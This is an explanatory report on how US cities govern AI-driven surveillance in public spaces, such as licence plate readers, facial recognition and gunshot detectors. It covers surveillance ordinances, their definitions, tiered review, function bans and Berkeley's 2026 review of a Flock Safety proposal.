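# Local control over AI systems in public spaces

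## What a city can control, and which systems are at issue

Public-space AI is software that uses data gathered in streets, parks, transit and other places open to all to detect, identify, predict or decide. Unlike an ordinary security camera, which only records, the software extracts information from the recording, such as a plate number, a name or a count of pedestrians, and often alerts somebody who can act on it. Local control means a city government or the city's residents decide whether such a system may run and on what terms. Much of the law on local control comes from the United States, where cities run their own police departments, which choose much of their own equipment.

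City governments also use AI for many other purposes. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared thirty government systems and found that federal agencies tend to use AI for surveillance and enforcement, while cities tend to use it to run services. The thirty systems are not a representative sample, and police equipment on city streets does not fit the pattern because it is municipal but intended for control.

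### From sensor to police stop

Licence plate readers (ALPRs) appeared on many city council agendas across the United States in 2026. A roadside camera photographs each passing vehicle. Flock Safety, a Georgia company that leases such cameras to police departments, describes how its system works in a document filed with a city's meeting papers. The images go to the cloud, where machine-learning software reads the plate and notes attributes such as the vehicle's make and colour. Police can search this record for up to 30 days. The software also checks each plate against a "hot list" and, if it finds a match, alerts police to the vehicle's location. An officer then decides whether to stop the car.

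License plate readers record every passing driver but send alerts only for the few vehicles on a list. In Oakland, California, 293 readers made more than 638 million reads in 2025, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*. That is roughly 6,000 a day for each camera, and very few of them pointed to a crime. The system may still be useful, since a single hit could find a missing child. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras* credits the technology with helping to recover 154 stolen vehicles and clear 244 criminal cases in about eighteen months, for some $75,000 a year. These figures do not show how many of the cases the police would have solved anyway.

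Mistakes can occur at each step. *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* (2025) notes that in footage recorded by citizens, a plate may be blurred or fill only a few pixels, which makes character-recognition software work less well. Police also ask for alerts on partial plates, because a fragment is sometimes all they have. In *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, Schneier quotes a speaker who gives the example of an officer looking for 34 DTM when the camera has read 34 10 DTM; officers learn to compare the two before they act. Wrongful stops and detentions still happen, and *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, lists them alongside cases of romantic stalking. Flock says that recipients flag nine alerts in a million as inaccurate. The trade magazine Security Management could not verify that figure, which would in any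 case leave out errors that nobody flagged.

The choice of hot list matters as much as the camera. Agencies that use Flock commonly let the system compare plates with lists from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which cover stolen vehicles, missing persons and other topics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants* (2026) that one of these lists targets immigrants on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. A city that approved license plate readers to find stolen cars may therefore be running a search that its council never discussed.

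Other systems follow the same chain with different sensors.

| System | Sensor | What the software produces | What a person then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence plate reader | Roadside or car-mounted camera | Plate, vehicle description, time and place; alert on a hot-list match | An officer checks the plate and decides whether to stop the car |
| Facial recognition | Street camera, tablet or phone | Similar faces from a photo database, in ranked order | An officer judges whether one of them is the same person |
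| Gunshot detector | Network of microphones | A suspected gunshot and its estimated location | A dispatcher sends a patrol |
| Video analytics | Fixed cameras | Objects, movements or events in the footage | An operator reviews the clip |
| Drone | Flying camera | Live video, sometimes with automatic tracking | A pilot or officer follows the scene |
| People counter | Camera, infrared beam or Wi-Fi receiver | Totals and flows | A planner changes a crossing or a timetable |

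Facial recognition depends the most on human judgment, because the software returns possible matches rather than a single identification. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) describes a system in the San Diego area in which an officer photographed a person with a tablet and the software searched a database of local booking photographs. Within ten to fifteen seconds, it displayed up to ten possible matches, ranked by confidence. If the officer confirmed one, the system then retrieved warrants and motor-vehicle records under that person's name.

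The categories in the table overlap in practice. Flock now sells video cameras, audio detectors and drones as well as plate readers, and BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* reports that the company reaches more than 12,000 communities. Software can also change what an installed device does. A camera that counts cars for the transport department can, with another program, pick out a particular car. A city that approves "cameras" has therefore decided little about what they will be used for.

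### The levers and who holds them

A city can act on these systems through its money, its laws, its property and its data, and different people hold each.

Cities' most visible form of control in 2026 was their spending. A council normally approves the budget and the larger contracts, while the police chief or the mayor's staff choose the product and ask for it. In November, after a hearing where dozens of residents urged it not to renew its Flock contract, the council of Columbia, Missouri, voted 5 to 2 against renewal (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*). Oklahoma City's council renewed its contract in August but imposed oversight terms on the company for the first time (Smothers, 2026, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*). Some decisions don't need to reach a council. In Aspen, Colorado, the police department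 gave up its two cameras before they went live, after residents complained (Peterson, 2026, *Aspen Police Department scraps Flock cameras*).

A city can drop a vendor but keep the technology. Reno's council voted 5 to 2 to sign a $21.8 million contract with another supplier, Axon Enterprise, whose plate readers will take the place of Flock's during the eight years it lasts (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). Fresno made the same switch weeks later, over residents' objections (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*).

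An ordinance can apply more broadly than a purchase contract because it can bind all of a city's departments, whichever company they buy from, until it is repealed. The council passes the ordinance, and the mayor usually signs or vetoes it. Where state law and the city charter allow, voters can also pass or repeal an ordinance by ballot measure.

A city's control through its property is narrower. Cameras on the public right of way need space, poles and power, and the city can refuse a permit or attach conditions to it. The council writes those rules, and a public works or transport department generally applies them. This control doesn't extend to private land. Flock Safety's *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* lists parking-lot entrances and neighbourhood access points among the places where customers log vehicles, and many of these are on private land. The city can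 still decide whether its police may use footage from cameras there.

A city can set rules for how long departments keep the data they collect, who may search it and who outside the city may see it. The council can set these limits, but the police department manages the accounts and sharing settings from day to day, so a rule can exist without anyone knowing whether it is followed. In July 2026, Cleveland extended its Flock contract by six months despite evidence that immigration authorities had accessed the city's cameras without its knowledge (Richmond, 2026, *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails*).

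Some systems are entirely outside a city government's control. San Diego's facial recognition system belonged to a regional information-sharing body with 82 member agencies. Elected representatives sat on the body's public safety committee, but Crump found that the real power lay with a subcommittee made up of law-enforcement officers and the district attorney. The public learned of the system in 2013, about six years after work on it began.

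### How local surveillance ordinances began

The modern ordinance repairs elected officials' control over spending, which federal grants had weakened. After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government made tens of billions of dollars available for local police equipment and training, and the grant programmes that Crump examined did not require elected officials to take part in choosing what to buy. Crump picked Seattle, Oakland and San Diego because journalists or nonprofit groups had exposed a purchase there, so the three cases show how such purchases happen but not how often.

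Seattle's city council had barred certain funds from paying for cameras in parks. The police used other funds and switched on three cameras in Cal Anderson Park in 2008 without telling the council. In 2010 the department bought a small drone with about $82,500 from a federal anti-terrorism grant. The council had authorised the grant, about $3.6 million, for training first responders, and its members learned of the drone from the press two years later. A wireless network with thirty cameras followed. Police officials told the council that these cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline, but did not mention that some would be in parts of downtown where many people lived.

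In 2013 the Seattle City Council voted 9 to 0 to pass *Ordinance 124142*, the first law of its kind in the country. It required city departments to get the council's approval before acquiring surveillance equipment, and approval of a written protocol before installing it. The protocol had to state the equipment's purpose and location, its effects on privacy, and who would have access to the data. Separate rules covered storage, retention and a log of who had viewed what. More than two years later, the police had not brought any acquisitions to the council. Crump could not tell whether the law had restrained the police or they were relying on the law's exceptions.

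In Oakland, by contrast, officials disclosed their plan but nobody paid attention. In July 2010, city staff asked a council committee for permission to accept $2.9 million in federal port-security money for a Domain Awareness Center, a hub that would connect the city's and the port's existing cameras and sensors. The committee asked no questions and approved the request in under two minutes. The full council then passed it as one of sixty-five items in a single vote. Staff asked for more money in July 2013, weeks after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency, and by then residents had begun to read the plans. Hofer (2016), in *How the Fight to Stop Oakland's Domain Awareness Center Laid the Groundwork*, recalls a plan for over 700 cameras, some in schools and public housing.

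At the decisive meeting in March 2014, 149 people asked to speak. A closely divided council limited the centre to the port, removed forty traffic cameras from it and banned data sharing without a council-authorised agreement. It also set up a citizen task force to write the privacy policy. The task force met 18 times in six months, and the council unanimously adopted its policy in 2015. Oakland's permanent *Privacy Advisory Commission* grew out of the task force's recommendations.

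Advocates had meanwhile drawn on these episodes to write model ordinances. *Making Smart Decisions About Surveillance* (Conley, Cagle and colleagues, 2014) offered one on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California. In June 2016 Santa Clara County became the first county to adopt such rules for all its surveillance decisions, according to the ACLU of Northern California. That September the national ACLU and sixteen partners began the Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) campaign in eleven cities (ACLU, *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*). The 2017 version of the CCOPS model bill (ACLU, 2017) requires a public hearing and a council vote before a department can even apply for a grant, the stage at which Seattle and Oakland had gone wrong.

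The ACLU has counted 24 jurisdictions with CCOPS laws, home to more than 18 million people. That total somewhat overstates the model's reach, because close to half of those people live in New York City, where the law requires the police to publish their policies but does not give the council a vote on the technology.

### Whose control it is

Although the campaign is named "community control", its model gives the binding vote to the city council. The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* (2017) calls for "express city council approval" and a "significant and meaningful role" for local communities. Council approval is a real change from control by a police chief, but it does not give control to the people the cameras record.

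Residents can have much less power than the word "control" suggests. A city informs them when it publishes which systems it plans to use or already runs. It consults them when officials must hear their views before deciding. Seattle's 2013 ordinance, for example, requires an outreach plan with public meetings, a comment period and a written reply from the department. Officials may still do the opposite of what they heard, as Fresno's council did. Residents decide only when officials cannot overrule them, for instance through a ballot measure or a rule that no system runs without the consent of a residents' body.

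An advisory commission's power can be easy to misjudge. When Oakland passed its surveillance ordinance, Ozer wrote in *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* that technologies would need "review and approval" by the commission and the council. But the city describes the commission's duties as advice and technical assistance. A council may give great weight to advice from a commission it trusts, but it can also ignore that advice.

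Some activists doubted from the start that council votes would give communities control, as AlterNet's *How Do You Stop the Surveillance State from Spreading* (2016) reported after the Santa Clara vote. Detroit's experience partly supports that doubt. Its police had acquired facial recognition without council approval, and years of organising produced an ordinance that now requires a hearing and a vote before any new surveillance technology is used. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that the ordinance was drafted in a way that kept the police department's operational discretion, and that officials had no category for residents' testimony about surveillance in a majority-Black city. On this account, residents' participation was recorded, but what they said could not change the terms of the decision.

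There is still a case for letting a council make the final decision. Its members answer to the whole electorate, while weeknight hearings draw people who have the time and are angry enough to attend. Crump admired Oakland's task force but thought few cities could copy it, because it depended on activists willing to give up their evenings for months.

### Why decide before deployment

Courts in the United States already review police searches under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable ones, but *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment* (Fidler, 2020) gives reasons for a city to add its own review. A court acts after the surveillance has happened and rules on the facts and parties in front of it. Nobody in a criminal trial is there to ask whether the whole programme should exist. Judges may also lack the technical details, since police often obtain equipment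 under non-disclosure agreements with the manufacturer or the FBI. Courts took up to a decade to agree on how the Fourth Amendment applies to some new devices, which police could use without a warrant in the meantime.

Fidler's evidence comes from tools that search or locate mobile phones, which the Supreme Court treats as especially sensitive. The argument is, if anything, stronger for street cameras. Rubinstein (2018), in *Privacy Localism*, describes a "public surveillance gap" in which constitutional and statutory protections against government surveillance in public places are weak, so a challenge may fail even when its facts are well known. Seattle's council gave this gap as a reason for its ordinance, acknowledging in the preamble that courts generally find no reasonable expectation of privacy in public settings and concluding that the city should therefore be careful. A council can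 weigh cost, error, data retention and the character of a neighbourhood, even if none of these amounts to a constitutional violation.

Early review has limits. It depends on reviewers understanding what they are approving, and Oakland's council in 2010 did not. Reviewers must also decide before anyone knows how the system will perform on local streets. Seattle once dealt with this by approving cameras in three more parks for a 21-month trial. The city auditor found no evidence that they had reduced crime, and the council ordered them removed. A local process also does not replace the courts. In Fidler's scheme, judges still have the final say, but they review police action taken under public rules instead of improvised practice.

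National regulators and AI developers also have authority over these systems. National regulation sets conditions for a whole class of technology across a country, and higher levels of government can sometimes override local law, a power known as preemption. Developer-level governance means the tests, release decisions and usage rules that an AI company applies to its own models. Vendors of street equipment make similar choices. Flock, for example, states that its plate readers contain no facial recognition and that customers control how they share data. A national regulator or a developer can change a product for every city that uses it, which a city council can rarely do. The council can decide whether a camera is installed at a particular junction and who may search its recordings.

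## Deciding which systems need review

The definition of surveillance technology in the local ordinance determines which systems a council reviews. If a system doesn't meet the definition, the department can buy it like any other equipment, without an impact report or hearing. In San Francisco and Seattle, city staff fill in a questionnaire before they buy, so a review depends on the buyers describing their own system accurately.

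### San Francisco's definition, clause by clause

The City and County of San Francisco (2019) adopted a law, since amended several times, whose definition of surveillance technology begins with "any software, electronic device, system utilizing an electronic device, or similar device". Because software counts on its own, a department that buys a new program for cameras it already owns has acquired surveillance technology.

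A system must be "used, designed, or primarily intended" for a certain purpose, and any one of the three is enough. For example, a drone that a fire department bought to inspect roofs would come under the law once the department used it to watch people, even though nobody designed or intended it for that. The San Francisco Controller's Office leaves out the word "used" when it quotes the definition in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), its audit of the city's compliance. Under that shorter version, a department could argue that a general-purpose tool never qualified, whatever staff did with it.

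San Francisco's wording covers technology meant to "collect, retain, process, or share" information, while Berkeley's includes only collecting. Video analytics software that searches another organisation's footage processes information without collecting any, so it fits San Francisco's wording more clearly. Berkeley partly closes the gap by listing facial recognition software and social media analytics among its examples.

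Under the last clause, the information can be audio, visual, thermal, biometric or even olfactory, but it must be "specifically associated with, or capable of being associated with, any individual or group". The word "capable" makes this clause very broad. Anyone with access to vehicle registrations can link a plate number to a name, so a department cannot avoid review by promising not to look up the owner. The definition does not limit how much effort or extra data the association may take, so it is unclear whether anonymous sensors are covered. An infrared beam that records only a daily total reveals little about anyone, while a camera-based counter captures people's faces before producing a count. The Controller's Office treats even an anonymous people counter at a park entrance as covered.

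The law names many common systems as examples of technology that needs review, including licence plate readers, closed-circuit cameras, gunshot detectors, toll readers, body-worn cameras, and software that forecasts crime. It exempts seventeen types of technology, which fall roughly into six groups.

| Group | Exempt types |
|---|---|
| Office and records | Ordinary office hardware; databases of routine business records; databases holding no surveillance data, such as payroll; cybersecurity systems |
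| Buildings and infrastructure | Door-access and staff-identification systems; controls for traffic lights, street lights and utilities; devices used solely to secure city facilities and vehicles that are not generally open to the public |
| Simple devices | Radios, phones and email for internal use; handheld cameras and recorders worked by hand; binoculars and night-vision equipment that cannot record or transmit |
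| Particular services | Medical equipment; parking ticket devices |
| Police systems | Recording in interview rooms and holding cells; dispatch, booking and records systems; early warning systems |
| Other safeguards | Information people give voluntarily to obtain a city service; technology that already needs the approval of the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, under state law |

Separate provisions exempt some law-enforcement uses according to which agency runs the system.

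Most of these exemptions sensibly keep photocopiers and payroll out of public hearings, but an exemption written for mundane equipment can also cover powerful technology. Rebecca Williams reviewed sixteen local surveillance laws in 2021 for the Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post* and found that many excluded cameras attached to government property, medical equipment or parking citation devices. Williams warned that a city could mount a powerful camera on a street light, which is government property, and never review it.

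### How Seattle's definition treats algorithms

Seattle replaced its 2013 ordinance with a broader one in 2017. Seattle's current definition covers technology meant mainly for watching or analysing what identifiable people do and where they go, if this is reasonably likely to cause concern about civil liberties, free speech, racial equity or social justice. Cambridge, Massachusetts, uses nearly the same words. This test is narrower than San Francisco's because it depends on what a system is mainly for rather than on what its data could reveal, and because somebody must also judge whether the public would have reason to worry.

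*Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) examined whether municipal surveillance laws could help cities oversee algorithms. It used Seattle's 2017 ordinance as its main case and surveyed efforts in five other cities. Many of the devices these laws covered had algorithmic components, although lawmakers had not written the laws to regulate algorithms. The laws also included procedures that algorithmic oversight would need: detailed descriptions of each technology, public engagement, and rules on acceptable use.

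In notable cases, government employees did not realise that a technology already covered by the law relied on algorithms or machine learning. Such a mistake can change what a review examines. If staff describe a plate reader as a camera, reviewers may ask who can see the images and for how long, but not how often the software misreads a plate. Young and colleagues recommended that laws distinguish more finely between types of analytic and information systems, and that cities build risk assessment into the process.

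Seattle's more recent records point to a different gap. The city's chief technology officer must send the council a quarterly list of the technologies reviewed and the reasons for each decision. Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025) covers 57 technologies and projects, of which staff classed two as surveillance. One was GrayKey, a police tool for getting into locked phones, which an existing impact report already covered. The other was FlashCAM, a motion-triggered camera that the parks department uses against vandalism. Staff found that FlashCAM collects personally identifiable data and raises reasonable concerns about civil liberties or equity, but exempted it because people receive a clear opt-out notice, even though the obvious way to opt out in a park is to stay away from the camera.

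None of the 57 reviews led to a new surveillance impact report. They cover only one quarter, and most of the items deserved to pass, including software for tracking municipal bonds and digital locks for gun safes. Staff also reviewed Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant described on the form as AI built on large language models. That review stopped at the first question because Copilot's primary purpose is not to observe people. The form has no question about whether a system uses machine learning or how often it is wrong.

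That matters more for TransSuite, a traffic management system on the same list, which adjusts signal timing to live traffic. It is public-space AI in the ordinary sense, since it makes decisions from data gathered in the street, but the surveillance ordinance doesn't cover it because it does not mainly observe identifiable people. Bad signal timing could still leave one neighbourhood waiting longer than another, and a city that wants to find out whether this happens needs something other than a surveillance law.

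Seattle at least publishes a list of the systems that staff decided were not surveillance, which is partly why Williams found its reports the most comprehensive of the sixteen jurisdictions'. The list lets residents dispute particular classifications, such as the finding that OffenderWatch, a police database on registered sex offenders and their locations, does not meet the definition of surveillance.

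### One procedure or several tiers

Once a system falls under San Francisco's law, the department generally has to write an impact report and a use policy, take the policy through a public hearing and get the Board's approval. In a 2025 audit, the San Francisco Controller's Office objected that the procedure is the same however much a system affects privacy, so an anonymous people counter goes through the same steps as a drone capable of facial recognition. The city had one full-time employee administering the ordinance, and 31 technologies from before 2019 still lacked approved policies. Broad definitions can produce odd results in other cities too. Williams found that Cambridge's surveillance reports included its motor-vehicle registry website and TweetDeck, a tool for managing social media accounts.

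San José, at the other end of the bay, sorts proposed uses by risk. The Controller's Office describes three criteria that the city's Digital Privacy Office applies:

- **Impact.** A use that allocates resources to youth programmes or makes a junction safer ranks lower than one that detects or punishes illegal acts or affects someone's credit score.
- **Personal data.** Anonymous data ranks lowest, data that identifies someone ranks higher, and health or criminal records rank higher still.
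- **Consent and notice.** Recorded consent after a detailed explanation ranks lower than little or no notice.

San José assigns risk tiers to uses instead of devices, so one camera can fall into different tiers depending on what staff do with it. Low-risk uses can usually go ahead with minimal review and no written plan. For a mid-risk use, the department must draft a use plan, post it for public comment and report on it every year. A high-risk use also requires in-person outreach and a published privacy review, which the city manager's office and then the city council evaluate.

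The Controller's Office thinks San Francisco could streamline approvals and concentrate on riskier systems if it did the same. That is plausible, but San José had four full-time employees and one part-time employee on its privacy and AI team, so some of its better oversight may come from having more staff.

 

Atlanta's council adopted a tiered review system in December 2026, when it passed Ordinance 26-O-1401 (Toone, *Atlanta City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance*, 2026) by 14 votes to 0 (DiRienzo, *Atlanta approves three-tier review for police facial recognition*, 2026). The ACLU of Georgia's *Protect our Privacy* (2026) described the bill's three levels four days before the vote, and the adopted wording may differ in detail. Level I covers routine equipment such as dashboard cameras and cameras watching City Hall. Level II includes licence plate readers, gunshot detectors,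 new camera networks and some drone programmes. Level III covers facial recognition, persistent tracking of individuals, major links between databases, and AI that profiles, predicts, ranks or makes public-safety assessments about individuals. Departments must write an impact report and a use policy for Levels II and III, but only Level III requires a public hearing and the council's approval.

Atlanta's bill names AI that ranks or predicts, which is the kind of distinction Young and colleagues had asked for. The ACLU of Georgia still considered the bill too weak. It wanted impact reports for every surveillance technology, and a hearing and vote on every contract or donation above $20,000. But price is a poor guide to risk. A free trial of facial recognition software would fall below that threshold, whereas San Francisco's law expressly covers technology that departments acquire for free.

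### Four systems under three cities' rules

The table below shows the difference for particular systems. The San José column is based on the city's criteria, not on a record of the city's rulings. The San Francisco column does not account for the exemptions for law enforcement.

| System | San Francisco | San José | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| People counter | Impact report, use policy, hearing and Board vote | Probably low risk: no use plan | Not among the listed examples; closest to Level I |
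| Licence plate reader | Impact report, use policy, hearing and Board vote | Probably high risk: use plan, outreach and council review | Level II: impact report and use policy |
| Gunshot detector | Impact report, use policy, hearing and Board vote | Mid or high risk: at least a use plan and public comment | Level II: impact report and use policy |
| Drone with facial recognition | Full review of the drone; ban on using facial recognition | High risk: use plan, outreach and council review | Level III: impact report, use policy, hearing and council vote |

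Tiered review saves the most work on the people counter. Its data is anonymous and planners use it to run a park, so San José's only likely concern is public notice, which a sign could provide.

The two cities that sort systems into tiers treat plate readers differently. Plate readers rank high on all three of San José's criteria because they help police detect crimes, record data that can identify drivers, and operate without drivers' consent. Atlanta puts them at Level II, where the ordinance requires no council vote, even though plate readers were the reason the city wrote the ordinance. An audit had flagged 79 of 115,578 police searches for further investigation, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Atlanta City Council Unanimously Approves Sweeping Surveillance Oversight Ordinance* (2026), though the city said the flags were not confirmed violations. The council may still vote on a plate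 reader contract under its ordinary spending powers, but it would not have to hold a hearing on surveillance.

Privacy criteria work badly for gunshot detectors. A detector usually reports a sound and a place, not a name, so these criteria suggest a moderate risk. But a false alert brings officers to the scene expecting gunfire, which endangers whoever is there, whether or not the system holds data about them. San José's police department publishes annual reports on its gunshot detection under a use plan, so the city evidently does not treat it as low risk.

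Atlanta lists some drone programmes at Level II and biometric identification at Level III, so adding biometric identification software can move a drone up a level even if its hardware stays the same.

### When an approved camera gains a new function

Suppose a council approves cameras that count cars at a junction. A year later, the manufacturer sends an update that lets staff search the footage for a person in a red jacket. If the ordinance applies only when a department acquires technology, the department can switch on the search without going back to the council, because it hasn't bought or installed anything.

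San Francisco's law addresses this by regulating use as well as purchase. A department needs approval before it uses new or existing technology "for a purpose, in a manner, or in a location not specified" in an approved policy. Searching for a person is a different purpose from counting cars, so the update would need a new approval. But if the original policy authorised the cameras for "public safety", the department could argue that the policy already covered the search. San Francisco requires each policy to state which uses it authorises and which it prohibits, and much of the protection depends on keeping the list of authorised uses narrow.

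Exceptions can undo this. Williams found that fourteen of the sixteen laws had exceptions for events as they arise, such as emergencies, large gatherings and technical patches. Few people would want a public hearing before every security fix, but an unlimited exception for patches would also let the jacket search avoid review. A drafter can limit the exception to patches that add no new way to identify, track or analyse people.

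The exemptions need similar care. San Francisco exempts handheld cameras only if they are limited to manually capturing and downloading recordings, so a camera that gained automatic face matching would lose its exemption. The exemptions for parking ticket devices and traffic-light controls have no such limit.

Even with good drafting, somebody has to notice the update. San Francisco's questionnaire comes before a purchase, so an update under an existing contract would not trigger it. A city could require the vendor to announce new functions and leave them switched off until the department has checked its policy.

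### Banning a function

A city can also ban a function in advance, so that no review can permit it. San Francisco forbids its departments to obtain, keep, access or use facial recognition on city-issued products, or information derived from it. A department cannot use the function, however favourable the impact report, unless the law changes. Voters partly changed the law in 2024, when they exempted police drones in vehicle pursuits.

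Bans depend on definitions as much as reviews do. Williams reported that San Francisco had to amend its ban after officials realised that it covered the iPhones city employees carried. A department may now possess a device with built-in facial recognition if it did not acquire the device for that purpose, needs the other functions for essential work, cannot delete the feature and does not use it. Before buying such a device, the department must record in writing that the product is unavailable without the feature. Under these conditions, if an update adds facial recognition to a camera and staff can delete it, leaving it installed appears to break the law even if nobody turns it on.

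One argument for bans is that reviews tend to approve systems even when there is evidence of harm. Williams found that six jurisdictions, including Oakland, Seattle and San Francisco, had reviewed licence plate readers and apparently approved them all, despite evidence of discriminatory effects. Some campaigners, such as the Stop LAPD Spying group, have called for an end to the CCOPS campaign. Critics of oversight laws argue that these laws entrench surveillance by giving it a formal procedure. A ban also spares a small city the work of judging each new product.

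But a ban on one function can leave the underlying practice in place. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, whom Williams quotes, argued that banning facial recognition changes little if systems identify people by their phones instead. A ban also applies to every use, including ones that residents might accept on strict terms. It makes most sense where limits on access or retention would not remove the harm. The terms matter a great deal for plate readers, because deleting non-matching plates within minutes is very different from keeping a month of records of everyone's journeys.

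Cities can combine methods. Williams suggested a broad definition based on principles, with a separate list of prohibited technologies that officials can update. In California, the City of Sebastopol's *Surveillance Technology and Community Safety Ordinance* combines mandatory council review with a ban on certain technologies. In Alaska, the Anchorage Assembly's *AO No. 2026-108* (2026), proposed in August, would require the Assembly to approve each acquisition, limit how long the city keeps surveillance data, and forbid the city to join outside surveillance networks. The last two rules cover what the city does with its data, so they would still apply if a vendor changed the camera or the software.

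## Taking a proposed system through review and a vote

Most cities with surveillance-technology ordinances follow much the same steps to review a proposed system. The department proposing it writes an impact report and a draft use policy, publishes them, takes them to an advisory commission and a public hearing, and asks the council to find that the benefits outweigh the costs.

Berkeley, California, took an unusually large proposal through these steps in 2026. Its police already leased 52 license plate readers from Flock Safety. In March they asked the city council to add drones, 16 fixed street cameras, live feeds from private cameras, and software to search the combined records, all from the same company. The contracts could have cost about $2.1 million if the city had exercised every option.

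### The impact report

Under the Berkeley Municipal Code's *City Council Approval Requirement*, the city manager needs the council's approval before seeking a grant for surveillance technology, acquiring it (even for free), using approved technology in a new way, or agreeing to share it with an outside body. The request must go on the action calendar, where members take up items one at a time. This guards against approval in a batch vote, which is how Oakland approved its surveillance hub in 2010.

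Berkeley calls its impact report a surveillance acquisition report. In it, the department must describe the technology and its purpose, where it will go, what it costs, what data it gathers, and how secure that data is. The department must also explain how the technology might harm civil liberties and how it would limit that harm. The report must also cover the role of outside companies, the experience of other places, and the alternatives.

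The section on alternatives is easy to fill in badly. In *Surveillance Technology Procurement* (2026), Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, a civilian body that oversees the police, found that the 2023 report introducing plate readers considered one alternative, more police resources, and compared no other suppliers. The council accepted the report in July 2023 and approved a contract with Flock that October.

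It is hard to say whether an impact report should name a product. In 2026 a council committee told the police to remove references to particular vendors, so that the report would not favour one before the city had taken bids. But many of the risks depend on the product's default settings, the company's rights over the data and the features an update can switch on. The Board complained that the police got approval for a general type of technology and then chose the supplier informally. One solution is to review twice, first the general technology and then the chosen product with its contract. Berkeley's council left room for this by reserving the right to edit its policies after the city picks a vendor.

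Seattle brings in outside reviewers at this stage. A working group of community members writes a privacy and civil liberties assessment, which becomes part of the impact report. This gives council members a second opinion alongside the department's account, but it lengthens an already slow process.

### Twelve elements of a use policy

The impact report describes the system's possible effects, while the use policy sets out what staff may do with it. The City of Berkeley's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Submissions for Community Video Streams and Investigative Software* (2026) lists the twelve elements that the city's ordinance requires every use policy to address.

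| Element | What the policy has to settle |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the city wants the system for |
| Authorised use | What staff may and may not do with it |
| Data collection | What the system records |
| Data access | Who may see the data, and by what procedure |
| Data protection | How the city keeps everyone else out |
| Civil liberties and rights protection | How the rules prevent harm to people's rights |
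| Data retention | How long the city keeps the data, and why |
| Public access | Whether members of the public can obtain the data |
| Third-party data-sharing | Which outside bodies may receive it, and on what terms |
| Training | What staff must learn first |
| Auditing and oversight | Who checks the use, and what follows a violation |
| Maintenance | How the city keeps the system secure and in working order |

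A department can address all twelve and still leave a policy vague, so the wording needs its own review. The police had proposed to watch live private video only during active incidents. After the committee asked for clearer rules, the police added that an officer must enter an incident number in the system's log before watching and must stop when the incident closes. An auditor can check for that number. The revised policy also provides for audits twice a year, in which reviewers confirm that each entry in a sample of the log matches a real case and an authorised user.

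One of the committee's eleven requests was about AI. The police replied that no system would start or carry out an investigative action without a person's approval. They would treat anything the AI produced as a lead and look for independent corroboration before detaining or charging anyone. They planned to apply these principles through the tender, by requiring bidders to explain how their products keep a person in control and to list any action a product can take without one. The city will learn from the bids what it is buying, but officers are bound only by what the final policy says.

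### Notice and commission review

Cities differ on how much time they give reviewers. Oakland requires staff to publish the documents at least 15 days before the council's hearing. New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020 requires the police to post a draft policy 90 days before they use a new technology and gives the public 45 days to comment. The police commissioner then decides what to change, and the council does not vote, so residents who object can only try to persuade the police. This process does make the tools public, and it suits a department that wants to act without political negotiation.

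Oakland provides the model for a standing commission. A City of Oakland staff report proposed that the mayor appoint nine members, at least six of them residents, subject to council approval. CityLab (2019) described monthly meetings between volunteers from each district, the city's chief privacy officer, and representatives of the police and the mayor's office. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can go to the council without one, so the commission can't block a proposal by delaying.

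A permanent body also gets faster with practice. Oakland's first citizen task force needed 18 meetings to write a policy for the city's surveillance hub. The committee that followed wrote a policy for thermal-imaging cameras in two meetings, because it could adapt the earlier text. Later, the Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) specified when staff must notify the commission and when they need a council vote. It also prohibited the city's use of biometric surveillance and predictive policing, so the commission no longer has to review proposals for either.

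Berkeley sends police technology to its Police Accountability Board rather than to a privacy commission. Such a board knows the police department well, but a privacy commission can also review cameras used by the parks and transport departments.

The Board received the most important document, the draft master contract with Flock, less than 27 hours before its March meeting. The council later moved its own special meeting up from 2 June to 7 May without consulting the Board. The technologies had been discussed at 23 public meetings over more than three years, but most of those meetings dealt with one technology at a time, and few could have dealt with the contract that joined them together. Flock also added commercial pressure by offering a 10% discount, worth over $100,000, if the city signed by the end of March.

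### One company's platform

The City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026), which went to the council in March, presents the staff's case for a single supplier. Staff argued that a single platform would speed up the response to emergency calls, because an analyst could send a drone, open nearby cameras and look up a vehicle from one screen. They also argued that it would help with oversight, since it would have one set of access logs and one audit trail. Of the several competitors they looked at, staff thought Axon came closest, but its plate-reader software did not offer alerts or hot lists.

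They also defended the cost. The city would give up three police officer positions, saving about $870,000 a year, which is more than the annual subscriptions for drones and plate readers. Flock had accepted every change the city attorney asked for, including financial penalties for data breaches, and the city would own its data.

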